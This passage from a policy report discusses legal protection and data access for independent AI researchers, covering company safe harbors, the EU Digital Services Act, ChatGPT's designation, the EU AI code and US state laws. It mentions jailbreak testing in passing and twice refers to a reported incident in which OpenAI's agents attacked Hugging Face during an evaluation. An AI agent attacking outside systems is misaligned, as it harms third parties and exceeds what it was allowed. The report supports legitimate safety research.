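A company's safe harbor cannot stop a prosecutor. It would help indirectly, because the government would find it hard to prove unauthorized access if the system's owner had authorized it. But some acts are illegal whether or not the company consents. In some places, generating certain images is illegal even for red teaming, and the clearest danger is sexual material involving children. FLARE-AI's first step includes a question about such material, and it directs people to the authorities instead of accepting it. A researcher who wants to test whether an image generator will produce such material needs the government to grant legal protection.

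A company's safe harbor promise also can't bind other companies, as GitHub states in its own policy, and many AI products run on another company's model. A researcher testing a bank's customer service chatbot that runs on GPT-6.2 Astra would need permission from both the bank and OpenAI, because neither can waive the other's right to object. Testing whether a jailbreak works on five companies' models would require five safe harbors. HackerOne's framework likewise covers only systems that the adopter owns or controls.

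Companies can also change their policies. Anthropic may revise its policy at any time, and although the old version still applies to vulnerabilities that researchers have already disclosed, someone halfway through a study would have no assurance that it still covered them. If a company is sold, a buyer of the whole company would probably inherit its promises, but a buyer of only its models might not. In either case, a researcher could argue that the work was authorized when they did it, so it would help to save a dated copy of the policy before starting.

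A safe harbor also provides no money, time or deeper access. The doctoral student in the earlier example expected $25,000 of value from the test and $10,000 of costs apart from legal risk, so they would go ahead if the chance of a $1 million legal loss fell below 1.5%. That chance started at 2%, so a safe harbor would have to remove just over a quarter of the risk, and even an imperfect promise might be enough. The same promise would make almost no difference to a $74,000 search for rare agent failures.

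If the real chance of a lawsuit is as low as the 0.3% estimated earlier, the promise would mainly help by reassuring the university lawyer who has to approve the project. A lawyer can approve a study much more easily with clear permission than with an argument that nobody has sued yet.

### Could it protect the wrong people?

A criminal caught jailbreaking a model could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what people did. Someone who sold a jailbreak, stole data or never reported the flaw would have broken the rules and could still face a lawsuit. This is a strong answer for the legal safe harbor, because a court can look at the whole record afterward.

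This answer is weaker for the technical safe harbor, because the company has to decide whether to close an account while the queries are still arriving. Fifty requests about growing a dangerous virus look much the same whether they come from a biologist testing the safeguards or from someone who wants the virus, and if the company waits for proof, it may act too late. Advance approval handles this better than appeals do, at least for the most dangerous subjects. For tests of bias or bad financial advice, a company could leave accounts open and investigate later, since the answers would be of little help to a criminal.

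A safe harbor might also encourage poor research, adding to the weak bug reports, many of them AI-written, that companies already receive. But a company can refuse to pay for a useless report, or to read a second one from the same person, without threatening to sue.

### Putting the protection into law

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, a 2024 memo to the US government, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre noted that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security research but had not yet done the same for AI safety research. A year later, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues argued that lawmakers should require safe harbors if companies wouldn't adopt them voluntarily. No US law seems to require them yet.

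The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, introduced in the US Senate in December 2022, would have shielded researchers and journalists who collected public information from social media platforms, if they protected users' privacy. It would have blocked both civil claims and criminal charges, which no company's promise can do. Congress didn't pass it, and it wouldn't have covered someone questioning a chatbot.

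Since February 2023, Belgian law has allowed people to look for vulnerabilities in an organisation's systems without its permission. They must intend no harm, go no further than necessary, report promptly to the organisation and the national cybersecurity centre, and get the centre's agreement before publishing. The organisation therefore doesn't decide whether researchers may look or publish, which addresses the main complaint about sole discretion. But the law covers only security vulnerabilities, so it probably wouldn't protect a study of political bias.

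A law for AI research could adopt Belgium's conditions and extend them to any harmful behaviour that a company's own policy forbids. One set of rules would then protect a researcher who tested five companies' models, and a company's new owner or chief executive couldn't withdraw that protection. But legislatures take years to pass laws, a Belgian law doesn't stop a lawsuit in California, and a definition of good-faith research written in 2026 might not fit the systems of 2030 well.

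The law would have to deal with account suspensions separately. Lawmakers could require the company to give a decision with reasons within, say, ten working days and to allow an appeal to someone outside the company. This would take some staff time, but the company could still suspend an account at once when it saw a real danger.

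## Does a legal right of access work better than a company's promise?

A legal right helps most when a company doesn't want to cooperate, because a regulator can fine the company for refusing. But enforcement is slow, and applying can take more paperwork than most researchers can manage. The European Union has tested such a right most fully. Its law is forcing X to give researchers free data again, but by then almost four years will have passed since the company announced the end of free access. The same law lets researchers apply for data that platforms don't publish, but regulators had apparently approved no applications by mid-September 2026, almost 11 months after that route opened. American state laws make AI developers publish safety documents but give independent researchers no access to the models.

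### Two ways to ask for data

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces those rules. According to Peers (2026) in *Digital Services Act*, the Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover and add daily penalties if the company still doesn't comply.

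Article 40 of the act gives researchers two rights.

| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Non-public data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| In effect since | 2023 | Late October 2025 |
| Examples | Posts that anyone can see | Reshares outside the platform, posts that users reported, internal moderation rules |
| Who qualifies | Researchers with no commercial interest who can keep the data secure | The same, but they must also belong to a research institution and publish their results free |
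| Who decides | The company | The regulator in the country where the company has its EU base |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay" | 80 working days for the regulator's decision |

Both rights cover only research into "systemic risks" in the EU, such as illegal content or harm to elections, children or public health. The researchers can live anywhere.

The route to non-public data has several steps:

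1. The researcher applies through an online portal, to the regulator in their own country or the one where the company is based.
2. If they apply at home, that regulator gives an opinion, which isn't binding.
3. The regulator in the company's country decides whether to approve the researcher and the project.
4. If it approves, it formally requests the data from the company. The company has 15 days to ask for changes, on the ground that it doesn't have the data or that sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets. It must then propose an alternative.

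The company can therefore object, but it doesn't make the final decision. That is a clear improvement on the research programmes and invitations described earlier.

### What it took to change X's behaviour

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the act. Of that, €40 million was for obstructing researchers who wanted public data. The rest concerned X's blue checkmarks and its advertising records.

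The Commission's decision describes in detail how X obstructed access (Marsh and Seiling, 2026, *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*). For five months after the right took effect, X had no process for assessing applications and granted none. In May 2024, it accepted 4.7% of applications. Three employees handled the applications part time. X sometimes left applicants without an answer for more than a month, but gave them two weeks to answer its questions. It often asked for more information on one point and then rejected the application on another.

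Such a low acceptance rate makes even a free application expensive. Suppose each application takes 40 hours, valued at the $30 an hour used earlier for the doctoral student. At X's acceptance rate in May 2024, researchers would have spent about $25,500 worth of time per successful application. If three-quarters of applications succeeded, the cost would fall to $1,600.

The Commission rejected most of X's reasons for denying researchers access. It held that X couldn't charge researchers for public data or exclude them because they lacked an affiliation or lived outside the EU. X had also interpreted "systemic risks" so narrowly that it could reject a study of election interference in several countries because the study wasn't exclusively about the EU. The Commission replied that such a study can still help explain risks in the EU.

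The part of the decision on scraping may be the most useful to researchers. The Commission found that a contract banning qualified researchers from collecting public data themselves is "in direct contradiction with Art. 40.12". Researchers also don't have to apply to X for permission before they start. X can still interrupt their work by blocking them, and they then have to show that they meet the conditions and ask to continue. A Commission decision also doesn't bind a court in California.

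Enforcement took so long that a doctoral student who applied for access when the right took effect could have finished a degree in the meantime. The Commission published its preliminary findings in July 2024 and fined X 17 months later. It accepted X's plan for complying on 16 July 2026 (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). Il Sole 24 Ore reported that X then had six months to carry it out, which runs to mid-January 2027.

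Researchers also have no obvious way to speed this up. Marsh and Seiling say it is still unclear how to challenge an unfounded rejection. Peers adds that EU case law hasn't settled whether individuals can sue a large platform for breaking the act.

### Other platforms

In March 2026, researchers from the DSA40 Collaboratory, which tracks applications, reported that X rejected about three-quarters of requests and TikTok approved about three-quarters (Bruns, 2026, *Assessing the Operation of EU Social Media Data Access Mechanisms*). The tracker relies on researchers to report their own results, so it may miss many cases. But the large gap between the two platforms suggests that a company's attitude still matters a great deal when the company makes the first decision.

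Approval doesn't guarantee good data. Researchers have compared the data platforms gave them with data they scraped, and repeatedly found the official data incomplete or unreliable. Some application forms also demand information that Article 40 doesn't require. Bruns notes that the forms influence what researchers say they will study, a drawback that acceptance rates don't show.

In October 2025, the Commission reached similar preliminary findings about Meta and TikTok, saying that both might have set up burdensome procedures that often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. TikTok's high approval rate therefore doesn't settle whether it complies. The Commission has since accepted commitments from Meta, but *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* describes them as covering users' reports of illegal content and their complaints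 about moderation, rather than researchers' access to data.

A company can also settle a case by making binding commitments before the Commission reaches a final decision, as AliExpress did. Settlements can help researchers sooner than a fine that takes 17 months, provided the Commission checks that the company keeps its commitments.

### A right that needs a university's lawyers

Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi were better placed than most to use the route to non-public data. Their three-person team had two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities, and two of the three had taken part in a pilot of the procedure. They wanted to study whether paid influencers and live streams had given some candidates an unfair advantage on TikTok during Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened.

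The Irish regulator, which handles TikTok, rejected the application on 19 February 2026. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) reports that it failed on five of seven points. The applicants hadn't proved that they were eligible researchers, explained their independence from commercial interests fully enough, or shown that they could meet the security requirements. The regulator also wanted a better justification for the data and time periods they had requested, and more detail on how they would publish results without exposing personal data.

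Some of these failures had little to do with the quality of the research. Both applicants worked full time at universities, but they submitted the proof in a language that wasn't official in Ireland. They had also assumed that applying in the Netherlands would put them under Dutch law, when Irish law governed the decision.

Goanta and Iamnitchi now advise researchers to treat an application as a legal procedure that the whole university undertakes. The data protection officer, security staff, data managers and lawyers need to be involved from the start. If two universities take part, they may need a contract that sets out who is liable for a data leak. A small non-profit would struggle to assemble such a team, and a journalist without a research institution can't use this route at all.

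The two researchers mostly defend the strictness, because the data could expose people's private behaviour or weaknesses in Europe's elections, and a regulator that approves a careless project may have to defend its decision in court. They also concede that they applied before the Dutch and Irish regulators had issued much of their guidance, so later applicants should make fewer mistakes.

So far, though, there is little sign that later applicants have done better. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Eighty working days later was around 10 September, so all 49 should have had a decision by then unless the regulators had extended or paused the process. On 16 September, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, gave a conference talk on the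 procedure. According to notes on the talk in Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), regulators go through several rounds of questions with applicants and had not yet approved anyone.

Two weeks earlier, however, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) wrote in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that AlgorithmWatch was already using its vetted access to study whether Google's AI Overviews, the AI summaries above search results, take readers away from news sites. AlgorithmWatch may have applied but not yet been approved, which would explain the conflict. Even if it had the data, that would be one success in almost a year.

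A company's invitation can produce results much faster than a legal right of access. METR published its report on the Hugging Face attack four weeks after agreeing terms with OpenAI, while under Article 40 a regulator can take 16 weeks just to decide whether to request the data. But OpenAI's agreement with METR ruled out important questions, whereas applicants under Article 40 can choose their own question, though they have to justify it.

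### What researchers can ask of ChatGPT

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. It appears to be the only stand-alone chatbot on the list. OpenAI had reported 159.1 million EU users of ChatGPT's search function, about three and a half times the threshold for designation. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties.

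Vermeulen and Lemoine say that researchers will then be able to use both parts of Article 40. The meaning of "public data" is less clear for a chatbot, because normally only the person who asked sees the answer. On a narrow reading, the right would cover little more than conversations users have chosen to share publicly.

On a broader reading, it would cover any answer that an ordinary user could get by asking. The Commission's reasoning about X would then undermine OpenAI's ban on extracting output automatically, at least for qualified researchers studying risks in the EU, who could then test the chatbot by script. Nobody seems to have tested this argument. It also wouldn't allow researchers to jailbreak the model, because bypassing safeguards is different from collecting answers that OpenAI gives to everyone.

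The right to non-public data could fill a larger gap. Outsiders can test how ChatGPT answers a question, but they can't see how many people ask it. Marsh (2026) points out in *We Need Google Trends for AI* that a failure that occurs in 1% of answers may be serious if millions of people ask the question. A 1% error rate on a question about a voting deadline would mislead 20,000 people if two million asked it, but only two if 200 did.

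Researchers could ask for totals of this kind, or for data on how often the search function cites particular newspapers. But to do so, they have to describe data they have never seen. The act's rules require platforms to publish catalogues of what they hold, but Weller described the existing ones as highly superficial. The Hugging Face investigators had the same difficulty at OpenAI.

The designation also doesn't give researchers access to much of OpenAI's work. Many ChatGPT conversations don't involve a web search, and Vermeulen and Lemoine say it is not yet clear how far the rules cover them. They think OpenAI may have to assess the chat function as a "related system". Even if it does, researchers probably couldn't demand access to an unreleased model or to the business API. OpenAI's EU company is in Ireland, so applications will go through the same queue as Goanta and Iamnitchi's. Someone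 who applies in early January 2027 can expect a decision around the end of April.

### What the EU's AI code promises evaluators

The EU has separate rules for the models themselves. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

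Developers who signed the code agree to use independent outside evaluators before releasing a model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. The evaluators should get "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues note that the code says this may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes", but doesn't explain what each would involve. Their three access levels are meant to fill that gap. The code is more specific about time, treating at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

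The code goes further after release. Developers agree to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. They must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators. They also can't retaliate, legally or technically, over testing or publication if the evaluators follow certain rules, such as leaving user data alone and reporting flaws responsibly. A developer normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days.

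For evaluators who qualify, this comes close to both safe harbors that Longpre and colleagues proposed, with a shorter wait than their usual 90 days. It also sets the deadline that Anthropic's bounty rules lack. But the developer still applies the criteria and decides how many evaluators are enough. A student whose application is rejected has no more protection than before, and has no outside body to appeal to under the code.

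On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models. It can now demand information, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The code remains voluntary, but a developer that ignores it must show that it meets the act's requirements in another way. The act doesn't give outside researchers a right to test models.

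Before that date, Anthropic had signed the code but still gave two evaluators less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which suggests why enforcement matters. This doesn't prove a breach, because the code allows exceptions and treats 20 days as a guide. METR's joint exercise with four developers lasted 21 weekdays, so the companies can evidently provide that much time when they choose to. It is too early to tell whether the threat of fines will make this much time routine.

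### What American laws give outsiders

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing its risks, though they don't have to use any. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, but the law exempts those reports from public records requests. The public will get an annual summary from the state instead.

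The definition of an incident is narrow too. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents didn't trigger mandatory reporting, according to Goyal and colleagues, because the law focuses on death, injury and catastrophic risk from behaviour outside an evaluation. The agents attacked during an evaluation. The public learned the details because OpenAI chose to let outsiders investigate, so in that case a voluntary arrangement gave the public far more information than the law did.

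New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers to publish safety frameworks and gives them 72 hours to report serious incidents. Faster reports help the state respond, but they don't let a researcher check what happened. Neither state gives independent researchers a right to query a model for free, see its internals or be protected from lawsuits.

Illinois has passed the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The September 2026 White House accord is voluntary but should bring in auditors sooner. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The accord's minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know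 all the standards.

Congress is considering three main proposals on frontier AI, and all of them would rely on government evaluation. The FRONTIER Act would create a federal regulator but no binding safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing advanced models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies. Those evaluators could see far more than an API customer, but university researchers would gain nothing directly unless the evaluators published their findings.

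### Auditors whom the company pays

Audit laws can give a few people deep access, so it matters who those people depend on. The DSA already requires large platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. Platforms must give the auditors access to relevant data and premises, and the auditors can't sell certain other services to the platforms they audit for a year before or after the audit. The public can then read the reports.

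Reading these reports also takes work. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, call the platforms' risk and audit documents "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand". Their outlet, Tech Policy Press, built a free library where people can ask an AI assistant about the documents and get answers with page references. The library makes published reports easier to use, but it can't recover anything the auditor left out.

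AI audits have fewer established rules. AEF-1, a standard that Conrad Stosz and colleagues published in 2025, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, including "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". This sensibly ties access to what is being evaluated. But people can disagree about what is "sufficient", and because the standard is voluntary, no regulator can settle the dispute. An evaluator's main recourse is to decline the job or say publicly that the access fell short.

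Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties to the companies and to wait for a set period before moving between auditing and industry. They also propose standard contracts, so a company can't shop around for the most agreeable auditor, and a body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. That body would matter most for the little-known firms discussed earlier. A firm that fears losing a client might still report bad news if hiding it could end the firm's right to audit anyone.

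They also warn against expecting too much from a law that simply requires an audit. Of their four levels of assurance, the lowest matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. The highest would rule out serious deception by the company, but they say the top two levels aren't yet feasible.

The table separates what each set of rules gives to different outsiders.

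| Rules | The public | Independent researchers | Auditors and evaluators the company chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Risk reports, audit reports and advertising records | Free public data, and non-public data after vetting | Access to data and premises for a yearly audit |
| EU AI code (voluntary) | Some summaries of safety documents | No right of access, but they can apply to be evaluators | Free access to models, time to test them and protection from retaliation |
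| California and New York laws | Safety frameworks | No access to models | No required audit |
| Illinois law | Safety disclosures | No access to models | A yearly audit from 2028 |
| White House accord (voluntary) | No right of access | No right of access | Auditors hired by 31 December 2026 |

### Keeping the right and cutting the paperwork

Moving the decision from the company to a regulator removed a conflict of interest, but it also turned a research application into a legal case. Some of the extra work is avoidable. Researchers who want to compare how ChatGPT, Google and Bing handle an election must file a separate application for each, even if the same regulator decides all three. If each took 100 hours, the student from the earlier example would work 300 hours, worth $9,000, before seeing any data. Regulators could inspect a university's secure computer system once and let each new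 team describe only its project.

They could also ask for less when the data are less sensitive. Goanta and Iamnitchi's case for strict safeguards is strong when researchers want posts that users have reported, but much weaker when they want only the number of people who asked ChatGPT about an election last week. Marsh wants a public tool for AI modelled on Google Trends, which shows how interest in a search term changes without revealing who searched for it. OpenAI could withhold figures for rare questions that might identify someone. Researchers would still need to apply for more detailed records, but many could answer their questions without applying.

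Deadlines also need consequences. A US federal agency that misses its deadline for a records request generally can't charge for searching, but an applicant under Article 40 gets nothing if a regulator is late. Approving requests automatically when the regulator misses its deadline would be reckless for private data but reasonable for totals that identify nobody, because it would prevent a regulator's delay from blocking access as a company's refusal would.
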